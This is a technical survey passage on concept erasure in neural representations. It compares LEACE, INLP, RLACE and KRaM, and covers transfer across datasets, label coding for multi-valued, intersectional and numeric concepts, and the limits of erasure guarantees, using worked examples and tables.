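The same α determines how well an eraser transfers. Projecting out u_red shortens u_blue to √(1 − α²) of its original length. The table's values hold for blue classes that are four standard deviations apart and equally spread out in all directions.

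| α | Accuracy of the red probe on blue objects | Accuracy of a new blue probe after erasing u_red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 96% |
| 0 | 50% | 98% |

At an alignment of 0.9, the red probe works almost perfectly on blue objects, but erasing its direction leaves shape readable with 81% accuracy. Erasure therefore requires much closer agreement between datasets than detection does. In the truth experiments, probes also transferred well among the five kinds of statements, but erasing truth in one kind left it readable in the others.

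The theory also predicts when training produces an aligned concept. For a simple two-layer linear network, the final alignment is

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

The quantity ν compares the variation that depends on particular combinations of shape and color with the variation due to shape alone. Its value is νₓ in the network's inputs and νᵧ in its training targets. α is 0.6 if both values are 0.25, and 1 if either is zero. So a concept may lack a common direction because of the model's training data, however carefully someone later chooses the examples for the eraser.

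For two common types of nonlinear function, Yang and colleagues prove that applying the function to a layer's values cannot strengthen a positive alignment and usually weakens it. They tested a consequence of this by skipping one nonlinear step near the end of Gemma 4, a language model from Google. Alignment improved for all 18 concepts they tested, such as the difference between English and Spanish words. Transferred probes were at least as accurate as before for 17 of the concepts, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

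### Different methods on the same labels

Even with identical data, two methods can find different subspaces. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, judge a subspace by two properties. Containment means that the information about a concept lies inside the subspace and not outside it. Disentanglement means that the subspace has little to do with some other concept. They measure each property with two kinds of probe:

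- Retention is the accuracy of a probe for the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy of such a probe on what remains after removing the subspace.
- Purity is the error rate of a probe for the other concept inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate of a probe for the other concept on what remains.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues find the subspace with one set of examples, train the probes on a second and test them on a third. Many earlier evaluations used the same examples to fit the eraser and train the probes, in which case LEACE cannot show leakage.

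They applied this to BERT's representations of the biographies. The table compares LEACE with the subspace spanned by the weights of logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier. All values are percentages. For gender, the other concept is profession, and vice versa.

| Concept and method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
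| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

The logistic regression direction and the LEACE subspace predict gender equally well. But a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy after the logistic regression direction is removed, compared with 58.6% after LEACE. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate. A direction that predicts a concept almost perfectly can therefore be nearly useless for erasing it, because the representation contains the same information elsewhere. Erasing profession with LEACE reduced its leakage to the level of guessing but raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, because the two concepts are correlated.

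LEACE generalized less well to a model's representations of speech. Naowarat and colleagues fitted it to 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. After erasure, a probe still identified the new speakers with 54% accuracy, compared with 80% before erasure and 3% for guessing. When they fitted and tested LEACE on the same speakers, accuracy fell to chance. The method was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the speakers in the fitting data.

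### Two gender directions in GPT-2

An informal experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, shows that the choice of method can also change the effect on the model. The experimenter used sentences about men and women to find a gender direction halfway through the model's 48 layers, once with a single round of INLP and once with RLACE. RLACE trains a projection and a classifier against each other, so that the projection comes to remove whatever the classifier could use.

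The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6. After the single round of INLP, a new classifier could still tell the sentences apart with 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's output hardly changed. After RLACE, accuracy fell to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was appropriate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's preference for the matching pronoun fell from 0.87 to 0.82 with INLP and to 0.73 with RLACE, so most of the preference remained even after RLACE. The experimenter got similar results for left-wing and right-wing politics.

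INLP's direction separates the groups more clearly, while RLACE's direction has a larger difference between them and larger values overall. The first analysis of these results reversed the two methods because the titles of two plots were swapped. The measured effects stayed the same after the correction. They had seemed to show that GPT-2 relies on crisp distinctions, but now suggested that it relies more on features with large values.

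The experimenter later found an explanation in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, which compares INLP with projecting out the difference between the means. A made-up example with two coordinates illustrates it. The means of the two groups differ by 2 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, and the standard deviations within each group are 2 and 0.5. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of (0.5, 4), so it relies mostly on the second coordinate. The difference between the means is (2, 1), and the cosine between these two directions is 0.55.

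Projecting out the classifier's direction lowers the accuracy of a new classifier only from 87% to 68%. The means still differ by 1.85 in the first coordinate, so the edit hardly affects any later layer that uses this coordinate. Projecting out (2, 1) makes the means equal and reduces accuracy to 50%. No other projection of a single direction does this, so a successful run of RLACE should find a direction close to the difference between the means.

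LEACE uses both directions. For a binary label, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and Σ the covariance of the representations, its formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X]) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction in brackets estimates how much of the concept x contains, using the weights Σ⁻¹δ from linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier. The formula then subtracts that amount of δ. This also explains why, in the biographies, LEACE's retention and purity match those of linear discriminant analysis, while its leakage matches that of projecting out the covariance with the label.

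Some disagreements between methods occur because one method gives the direction for detecting a concept and another gives the direction for removing it. The two coincide if the representations vary equally in all directions. Wenkmann and Garreau found that different methods gave very similar concept vectors in their experiments, so the difference isn't always large.

A stronger effect on the model doesn't prove that RLACE found the model's concept of gender, because removing a direction with very large values can disrupt many things at once. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo, RLACE's direction had extremely large values, and removing it impaired the model on all topics. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, also reports that repeated runs of RLACE gave different results.

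### When a subspace belongs to the model

Every estimated subspace depends on a model, a set of examples and a method. We can reasonably call it the model's own subspace for a concept if new samples and different populations give nearly the same subspace, and if the model uses it for that concept. The cosine between directions is a poor test of agreement. A better test is to fit the eraser on one population and check whether a new probe can still detect the concept in another.

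None of the subspaces above clearly meets this standard. LEACE's gender direction worked fairly well on new biographies, but these came from the same collection. The general truth directions work across many datasets, but steering along them did not help the model answer questions. Steering along the domain-specific directions helped slightly, but those directions do not transfer to other domains. RLACE's direction changed what GPT-2 wrote, but the evidence comes from one set of sentences, and the method can give different results each time it is run.

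Until such evidence exists, it is more accurate to say that an eraser removes gender as it appears in these biographies, or truth as it appears in these statements. That may be all a user needs. For example, a hospital that fits an eraser to its own X-rays and releases only X-rays of the same kind doesn't need the eraser to remove the model's general representation of chest tubes. The distinction matters when someone applies the eraser to other data or cites its effect as evidence of how the model represents a concept.

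## What happens when a concept has more than two values?

The gender labels in most of the experiments so far have two values, so LEACE erases gender by removing a single direction. Race, religion and occupation have more values, and so does gender if the people collecting the labels allow it. The number of values in the label limits how many directions an eraser can find, and therefore which differences between groups it can remove.

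### One-hot labels and rank

*LEACE* uses one-hot labels. A concept with k values gets k columns, and each example has a 1 in the column for its value and a 0 in the others. For instance, with the columns "Christian", "Jewish" and "Muslim", a text about a synagogue would get (0, 1, 0).

As before, each column of the cross-covariance is the difference between one class mean and the overall mean, multiplied by the frequency of the class. The columns add up to zero because the frequency-weighted average of the class means is the overall mean. With k classes, any one column therefore follows from the other k − 1, so together they span at most k − 1 dimensions. Erasing three religions removes at most two of BERT's 768 dimensions, and erasing the 28 occupations in the biographies removes at most 27. Erasure removes fewer dimensions if the means line up, such as only one for three means on a straight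 line.

The number of directions erased depends on how the labels are coded. As *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) points out, a label stored as a single number gives a cross-covariance of rank one at most, however many values it has. Someone who codes three religions as 0, 1 and 2 therefore erases one direction, and the arbitrary order of the codes determines which one.

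Erasure can also remove more than k − 1 dimensions if an example can belong to several categories at once. The columns then no longer have to add up to 1, and erasure may have to remove a separate dimension for each category. *On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants* (2026) proves the corresponding result for discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups.

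For example, one online comment about religion may mention both Muslims and Jews. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) erased religion from GPT-3.5 embeddings of such comments, using six scores per comment instead of one category. Its nonlinear eraser moves the embeddings of comments with similar scores apart. After erasure, a probe's squared error in predicting the scores was up to 76% higher than with the best competing method, which had to divide each score into bins. Accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

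### Merged categories

Suppose three equally large groups have the mean representations A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4). A label that records only "A or not A" merges B and C into one group with mean (2, 2). The difference between the two labeled groups' means lies along (1, 1), and projecting out that direction moves the three original means to (0, 0), (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The table gives the distances between the means after this and other projections.

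| Label used to fit the eraser | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 4 | 4 | 5.66 |
| "A or not A" | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| "A or B", with C left out of the data | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Codes A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Three one-hot columns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the merged label, B and C stay as far apart as before. A's mean ends up halfway between theirs, which is all that guardedness for "A or not A" requires. If each group has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, a three-output classifier can still identify the group about 90% of the time, down from 97%.

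If C is left out of the data, the eraser makes A and B coincide, but C stays 4 away from both. With the numeric codes, the eraser makes A and C coincide, but if the codes of B and C were swapped, it would make A and B coincide instead. Only the three one-hot columns remove every difference. In this example that deletes both coordinates, but in BERT it would remove two of 768 dimensions.

Merging B and C does no harm if they already have the same mean. Checking whether they do requires labels that distinguish them, at least for a sample.

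### Binary gender as a modeling choice

Most research on gender bias in language technology uses two categories. *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) surveyed 176 papers in two rounds. In the first round, 118 of 126 papers considered only men and women, and in the second, more recent round, 41 of 50 did. Even papers that gave race or religion several categories treated gender as "the binary case". *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a review of 304 papers, also found that most treat gender as binary. Some studies examine bias against people whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, but *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) observes that researchers usually discuss these studies separately from gender bias.

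About a fifth of the papers in the first round and a third of those in the second acknowledged that gender is not binary but did not adapt their methods. Some had practical reasons. Devinney and colleagues quote one paper that kept two categories for compatibility with existing datasets and another that found too few examples of pronouns such as "ze". Singular "they" is more common, but models and researchers easily confuse it with the plural.

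If the labels come from "he" and "she", people with other pronouns are left out of the data, like group C in the third row of the table. The eraser equalizes the means of women and men, but its guarantee doesn't cover anyone else, so a classifier may still recognize them. If the labels come from a form that makes people choose "man" or "woman", people who are neither are recorded under one of these labels, and the eraser cannot target what distinguishes them from others with the same label.

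*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) gives partial evidence of how models represent non-binary people. English Wikipedia contained about 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and only 4,500 of "xe", most of which referred to an organization called Xe. In an embedding trained on this text, the nearest neighbors of "xe" were fragments such as "xa" and "gtx". Dev and colleagues also gave BERT sentences about someone's appointment that included a possessive pronoun, and had it fill in the matching pronoun in the next sentence. It was correct 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she", 52% for "they" and never for "xe" or "ze".

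The biases for nonbinary and transgender terms also differ from those for "man" and "woman". The cosine similarity with "doctor" was 0.81 for "man" and 0.79 for "woman", but 0.04 for "nonbinary", so occupational stereotypes matter less for "nonbinary". Instead, the embedding placed "transman" near "dishonest" and "careless". An eraser fitted to the difference between men and women may not remove such associations.

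Adding one more category would help only partly. Dev and colleagues warn against treating all non-binary genders as a single third group, and the example with A, B and C shows a technical reason. Erasure with the label "other" can bring that group's average into line with the averages of women and men while leaving the genders within it as far apart as before. Dev and colleagues also question whether discrete categories suit gender at all, since it can be fluid. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, objects to the two-sided form itself, which treats the genders as symmetrical opposites and equal distance as success. In Calado's view, this lumps stereotypes together with derogatory language and underrepresentation. More label columns would not fully answer that objection, because making the averages equal does not add text about a group to the training data.

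### Race and religion in word embeddings

In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended the word-pair method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to three racial groups and three religions. They trained embeddings on about 56 million sentences from Reddit users in the United States. They replaced the pairs with sets containing one word for each group, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" for religion. They then subtracted the mean of each set from its words and took the leading principal components of all the differences. The three differences within a set add up to zero, so they span at most two dimensions. Several sets together can span more, because the words in each set also differ in ways specific to that set.

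The measure of bias was the average cosine distance between words for the groups and words for stereotypes, where 1 means no association. Projecting out the subspace and then placing the words for the groups at equal distances from neutral words raised this score from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion and from 0.892 to 0.925 for race. The change for race was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03).

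A stricter test gave a less favorable result. For each profession, Manzini and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbors had originally leaned toward a given religion. They then correlated these counts with the professions' own original leans. If erasure had removed the bias completely, the correlation should be near zero.

| Dimensions removed | Jewish | Christian | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
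| 0 | 0.767 | 0.925 | 0.858 |
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0.736 | 0.832 | 0.712 |

Removing the second dimension lowered all three correlations, and removing the third made almost no difference, which fits the k − 1 rule for three groups. But the correlations remained high, and words with similar stereotypes still clustered together, so the word sets had captured only part of what the embedding associated with each religion.

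### Rare groups and the case for coarse labels

A fine-grained label works only if each group has enough examples. In the earlier example of sampling noise, two group means are 2 apart in 768 coordinates. If one group is very large and the other has only 100 examples, the estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.58 with the true one, and projecting it out leaves about 81% of the distance between the groups. With 10,000 examples of the rare group, only 14% would remain. The problem would not be visible in the fitting data, because the two means coincide there after the projection in either case.

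Pooling a rare group with a larger one can therefore be the better choice. If both groups differ from everyone else in roughly the same direction, the larger group's examples give a good estimate of that direction, and removing it helps the rare group too. If the two groups differ from everyone else in different directions, pooling helps the rare group little. In the earlier example, if C made up only 1% of the merged group, the merged mean would be (3.96, 0.04). The eraser would remove almost exactly the difference between A and B, leaving C about 4 away from A.

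### Combinations of attributes

Someone who wants to erase both gender and race can use a separate label for each or a joint label with a value for every combination. In a made-up example, four equally large groups have mean representations with three coordinates. The first coordinate depends on gender, the second on race and the third on the combination.

| Group | Mean before | After erasing gender and race separately | After erasing the joint label |
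|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| White women | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Black men | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| White men | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

After the separate erasures, women, men, Black people and white people all average (0, 0, 0), so no linear predictor of gender alone or race alone can beat a constant predictor. But Black women and white women are still 2 apart, so anyone who knows a person's race can use the third coordinate to predict gender. The order of the two erasures doesn't matter for guardedness, because once the representations have zero covariance with gender, any further linear edit keeps that covariance at zero.

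Erasing the joint label makes all four means equal, so the means for each gender and each race are equal too. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) makes the same argument about a model's predictions, that fairness across all combinations implies fairness for each attribute, but not the reverse. Researchers call it "fairness gerrymandering" when a model is fair for each attribute but not across combinations. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) illustrates this with a system that gives positive decisions to half of the men, half of the women, half of the lighter-skinned people and half of the darker-skinned people, but to a smaller share of lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women than of the other two groups.

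Erasing a joint label can remove more dimensions than erasing each attribute separately. For attributes with a and b values, separate erasure removes at most (a − 1) + (b − 1) dimensions, and joint erasure removes at most ab − 1. For the two binary attributes here, those limits are two and three. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* notes that this reduces statistical power. Ten binary attributes have 1,024 combinations, so erasing their joint label could remove all 768 of BERT's dimensions. Most of the combinations would also be rare.

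*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches using INLP. The first task was to detect hate speech in tweets whose writers had binary labels for gender, age, location and race. The four labels give 16 full combinations, or 80 groups including partial combinations such as "young women". Projecting out a classifier for each of the 80 groups removed 80 dimensions per round, and performance collapsed after four rounds, so the researchers removed only the main direction of the classifiers' weights in each round.

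They measured how far each group's detection rate was from the overall rate and averaged this gap over the groups. The average gap was 0.102 before erasure. When they accepted a loss of up to 10% in performance, it fell to 0.076 with separate labels, 0.064 with the 16 combinations and 0.054 with all 80 groups. When they accepted only 5%, the order reversed, and the gap was 0.079 with separate labels, 0.083 with the 16 combinations and 0.086 with all 80 groups.

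The second task was to tell nurses from surgeons in the biographies, with labels for gender and for whether the person's country was wealthy. INLP reduced the average gap from 0.100 to between 0.087 and 0.090, whichever labels it used. Rare combinations of gender and country may partly explain why the gap didn't fall further. Of the nurses, 87% were women and 97.5% came from wealthy countries, so if gender and country wealth are unrelated among nurses, only about 3 in 1,000 were men from countries that weren't wealthy. Models trained from the start under a fairness constraint did better than INLP, with average gaps as low as 0.028.

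These results are weak evidence about joint labels in general, because removing one direction per round does not guarantee equal means for all the groups. There is little other evidence from the standard erasers. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original papers on INLP, LEACE and five other projection methods do not include results for combined groups. *KINDER* does evaluate its own eraser on combined groups. That eraser applies a nonlinear transformation, then removes the directions along which the group means differ.

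### Concept values and task classes

The number of values a concept has is separate from the number of classes in a later task. A hospital may erase a two-valued concept, such as the presence of a chest tube, and then train a classifier that chooses among ten diagnoses. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that the number of task classes affects how much of a binary concept the classifier's output can reveal.

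When a task has two classes, a linear classifier for it gives a yes-or-no answer. Anyone predicting gender from that answer can only copy it, reverse it or ignore it, and each of these amounts to a linear classifier for gender. If no linear classifier can predict gender from the erased representations better than guessing, then predictions based on the answer can't either.

With three or more task classes, the argument fails because someone can assign several outputs to the same gender. For example, after the label "A or not A" is erased, the means of C, A and B lie on a line at −2.83, 0 and 2.83. A linear classifier for "A or not A" can cut this line only once, so with the same noise as before, its accuracy is at most 67%, the same as always answering "not A". But a classifier with one output each for A, B and C can cut the line twice. If B and C are both read as "not A", it is correct about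 90% of the time. Each of its three scores is a linear function of the representation, but choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step, and that step recovers the concept.

The result for two task classes also requires more than equal means. LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose four equally large clusters lie in the four quadrants of a plane, with women in two opposite quadrants and men in the other two. The means of women and men can be equal, but a line that separates one cluster of women from the other three clusters still classifies three-quarters of the people correctly.

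Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's representations of the biographies after erasing binary gender with RLACE. Linear classifiers then predicted gender at most two percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. Classifiers trained to distinguish two occupations also revealed little about gender across 15 random pairs. The researchers then trained classifiers with 2 to 64 outputs to reveal gender, and 4 to 8 outputs were enough to recover it perfectly. Because these outputs did not stand for occupations, the experiment does not establish how much an ordinary classifier for 28 occupations would reveal.

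Finer concept labels can prevent this leak in some cases. In the example with A, B and C, erasure with a three-valued label would make all the means coincide, so the classifier with three outputs would have no difference between them to use. In the example with four quadrants, gender has only two values and their means already coincide, so preventing the leak would require either labels for the four clusters or a nonlinear eraser.

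## What happens when a concept is a matter of degree?

Age, sentiment strength and word frequency don't divide naturally into categories. Someone who wants to erase such a concept can record it as a number or sort it into bins, such as "under 30", "30 to 50" and "over 50" for age. LEACE may remove different directions depending on which labels it is given, even if they describe the same people.

### Numeric labels in LEACE

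In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues cover numeric labels in one paragraph. The formula stays the same because its derivation never assumes categories. As with the numeric codes for religions, LEACE removes at most one direction, which is that of

Cov(X, Z) = E[(Z − E[Z]) X].

Each example counts in proportion to how far its label is from the average. If the average age is 40, a 70-year-old counts 30 times as much as a 41-year-old.

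The erasure guarantee is weaker for a numerical concept than for a categorical one, because it covers only linear predictors judged by squared error, not by every convex loss. When the concept Z is a number, zero covariance between Z and the representation means only that the representation has no overall linear trend as Z grows.

For example, let Z be uniform on −1 to 1 and let the representation be (Z, Z³). LEACE turns it into (0, Z³ − 0.6Z). The second coordinate has zero covariance with Z, so no linear predictor of Z can beat a constant in squared error. But multiplying that coordinate by −5/3 predicts Z with an average absolute error of 0.42, compared with 0.5 for the best constant. The coordinate and Z also have opposite signs when Z is between −0.77 and 0.77, so guessing the sign of Z from the coordinate can be right 77% of the time. Similarly, a company that erased age as a number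 might still be able to tell people over 40 from people under 40.

### How the coding decides what LEACE removes

Suppose Z is the sentiment of a review, from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the representation is (Z, Z²). The second coordinate measures how strongly the reviewer feels, whether the feeling is positive or negative.

Erasing the numeric label leaves Z² untouched because Z² and Z have zero covariance. Splitting the reviews at zero also leaves Z² untouched, because it averages 1/3 in both halves. Splitting them into three equal bins removes Z², because it averages 0.04 in the middle bin and 0.48 in each outer bin. Adding Z² as a second label column also removes it.

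| Label | What remains of (Z, Z²) |
|---|---|
| Z as a number | Z² |
| Two bins, split at 0 | Z² |
| Two bins, split at 0.5 | Z² − Z/3 |
| Three equal bins | nothing |
| Two columns, Z and Z² | nothing |

To see why, let μ(z) be the average representation of the examples whose label is z. For any coding f of the label,

Cov(X, f(Z)) = Cov(μ(Z), f(Z)),

so an eraser can only find directions along which μ(z) moves as z changes. If μ(z) moves along a straight line, two bins are usually enough to find that line. If it follows a curve, as it does here, one column misses part of it.

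### The costs of binning

Someone has to choose the boundaries between bins. *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification* (2025) mentions two common choices, intervals of equal width and intervals with equal shares of the data. The choice can matter a lot. With the split at 0.5, the quantity that remains in the table has a correlation of −0.54 with Z, so erasure leaves information about whether a review is positive as well as about its strength.

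Differences within a bin can also survive erasure. A coordinate equal to cos(3πZ) goes through one full cycle in each of the three equal bins, so it averages zero in all of them and LEACE leaves it unchanged. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes a similar limitation in a prediction method that sorts its inputs into bins. The method treats all values in a bin as identical, and no amount of data recovers the variation among them.

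Narrower bins reduce this problem, but each bin contains fewer examples, so its mean has more sampling noise, as happens with rare groups. If 5,000 people are spread evenly over 50 ages, each mean is computed from only 100 people, and many of the 49 directions that LEACE removes may be mostly noise.

### Transformations and extra columns

One can transform a number instead of binning it. The steps from age 20 to 40 and from 40 to 80 are the same size on a logarithmic scale, but the second is twice as large in years.

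The difference is extreme for word frequency. Suppose a collection of texts has equal numbers of words that occur 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times. The average count is about 2,222, so words that occur once get a weight of −2,221 in the covariance, words that occur 10 times get −2,212, and the most frequent words get 7,778. The eraser therefore compares the most frequent words with all the others and barely distinguishes a word that occurs once from one that occurs 100 times. With base-10 logarithms, the five weights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Bins with equal shares of the data avoid the choice between raw counts and logarithms, because taking logarithms doesn't change which words fall into which bin.

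Erasing one version of a number doesn't prevent linear prediction of the others. In the example with (Z, Z³), a linear predictor of Z³ can still do better than a constant prediction after LEACE erases Z. Using several versions as label columns, such as Z, Z² and Z³, prevents linear prediction of each one, and each added column can remove one more direction from the representation.

Adding columns has a limit, because LEACE ignores the size of a covariance. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes an extreme case where the label is a whole embedding with as many numbers as the representation. If the cross-covariance matrix is invertible, LEACE must set the entire representation to zero, even if some of the covariances are tiny. In a finite sample, chance makes most covariances slightly different from zero, so LEACE can remove a lot of unrelated information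 when the label has many columns.

### Curved representations in language models

The curves in real models can be complicated. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters in the current line so that it can break the line in the right place. The average representations for the counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. Even so, a linear probe, which reads a single direction, predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant. LEACE with the count as a numeric label would remove one direction and probably leave much of the curve.

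Gurnee and colleagues instead deleted the leading principal components of the 150 averages. This strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Their approach amounts to giving every count its own bin and removing only the strongest directions, which limits the damage from noisy averages.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found smooth curves for age and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B, and a loop for the days of the week. Labeling the days from 1 to 7 would fit the loop poorly because it puts Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Two label columns, containing the sine and cosine of each day's position on a circle, would fit better.

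Removing just one direction may still disrupt a particular use of the concept. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026) asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two numbers was larger. The model's representations of numbers were curved, but replacing only the part along one direction often changed its answer.

The main direction of the curve and the rest of it can have different functions. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small model to report the largest number so far in a sequence, then replaced parts of one number's representation with those of a larger number. When they replaced only the part along the main direction, the model ranked the number as if it were larger at 40% of the relevant positions but reported the larger number at under 1%. When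 they replaced everything except that direction, the model reported the larger number at 92% but ranked the number as if it were larger at under 3%. Erasing the main direction would probably impair the model's comparisons but leave the number readable, though neither study tested erasure.

### KRaM

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed KRaM (Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximizer), the nonlinear method that erased the religion scores in the previous section. It can use numeric labels without binning them because it needs only a measure of how similar two labels are. For ages, the similarity could be close to 1 for people aged 30 and 31 and close to 0 for people aged 30 and 70.

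KRaM trains a neural network that turns each representation into a new vector of fixed length. Let the rows of V be the new vectors for n examples, each with d coordinates. The spread of these vectors is

R(V) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) VVᵀ),

which is roughly the number of bits needed to store them with an error of ε. A second quantity, R(V | K), uses the same formula but first multiplies each entry of VVᵀ, the dot product of two examples, by the similarity of their labels. Training maximizes

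R(V | K) − λ |R(V) − b|,

where b is the spread of the original representations and λ sets how strictly to preserve it. The first term pushes examples with similar labels apart. The second keeps the total spread about the same, so examples with different labels have to move closer together.

The user still has to choose how quickly similarity falls as labels get further apart. If all ages count as similar, R(V | K) equals R(V) and contains no information about age. If each person is similar only to themselves, R(V | K) is constant and there is nothing to maximize. In tests, erasure first improved and then worsened as the range of labels that count as similar widened.

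The first test of KRaM used artificial data, with a label a drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of 100 coordinates had a mean of a and a variance of a. LEACE would remove the direction along which the mean moves. Dividing the label into more bins would not reveal another direction to remove, because all the means lie on one line. But the data would still have a variance of a along each of the remaining 99 directions. The average of the squared values along those directions estimates a with a mean squared error of about 0.007, so a nonlinear predictor could recover the label almost as well as before.

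The other dataset describes 1,994 communities in the United States. The researchers erased the share of residents who are African-American and then predicted the rate of violent crime. In the table, "neighbors kept" is the overlap between the half of the data nearest to an example before erasure and the half nearest to it afterward, averaged over examples. The other columns show the mean squared errors of a small neural network.

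| Method | Artificial: label error | Artificial: neighbors kept | Communities: label error | Communities: crime error | Communities: neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors | 0.174 | 0.50 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.50 |
| INLP with binned labels | 0.084 | 0.85 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.90 |
| KRaM, linear version | 0.083 | 0.75 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.69 |
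| KRaM | 0.109 | 0.67 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.59 |

A higher label error indicates better erasure only until it reaches the error of a constant guess, although Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues read higher error as better without this limit. For the artificial data, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of 1/12 ≈ 0.083. INLP and the linear version of KRaM both reach that level, so KRaM's 0.109 doesn't show that it removed more. At 0.109 the probe did worse than a constant, presumably because it overfitted. The probe may also have missed information that remained. INLP only projects out directions, and it preserved most of each point's neighbors, so the label could probably still be predicted from the variance of the remaining coordinates.

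For the communities, KRaM made the crime predictions almost independent of the erased share. A measure of how much the average prediction varies with that share fell from 0.058 to 0.001. INLP with binned labels reduced it to 0.0 and increased the prediction error less than KRaM did, so these results don't show that KRaM benefits from using unbinned labels. The comparison did not include LEACE.

KRaM also changes the representations a great deal, keeping only 59% to 67% of the neighbors, where random vectors would keep 50%. Some information may still survive in a different arrangement. When KRaM erased dialect from tweets, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 54.0% for predicting dialect, but only from 75.5% to 72.4% for predicting sentiment. In another test, it erased eight scores for gender and sexual orientation from online comments, and accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell from 91.9% to 90.1%.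 The researchers leave open how much distortion is needed to erase a concept.

### Evidence since KRaM

There is still little evidence on erasing graded concepts. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* focuses on discrete concepts, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bases its theory on a finite number of groups. Several studies from 2026 do erase numerical concepts, but mostly to find out what information a scientific model uses.

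The largest of these, *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), erased 63 features of brain recordings, most of them continuous, such as the power in a frequency band. It used three models and five clinical tasks, for a total of 945 combinations of feature, model and task. The eraser projects out the directions that covary with the feature, without LEACE's whitening step. A linear probe could read the feature in 847 combinations. In 648 of those, erasing the feature reduced task performance significantly, and by more than removing a random subspace did. The researchers erased one feature at a time, so some of these losses may come from correlated features.

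*Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026) is closer to a practical use. It removed transaction amounts from representations of transaction records by penalizing statistical dependence between the amounts and the representations during training, which doesn't require sorting the amounts into bins. The R² for predicting the amount fell by 22.2 percentage points, while performance on the main task fell by 1% to 2%. The penalty isn't guaranteed to remove all of the dependence.

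Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to a numeric label in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. The model, AION-1, estimates a galaxy's redshift, an indicator of its distance, from images and brightness measurements. The label was a logarithmic measure of how far the galaxy's light extends beyond its center. After the first of the model's 12 blocks, erasing one direction reduced the R² of a linear probe from 0.903 to 0. But after the attention step of the next block, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure.

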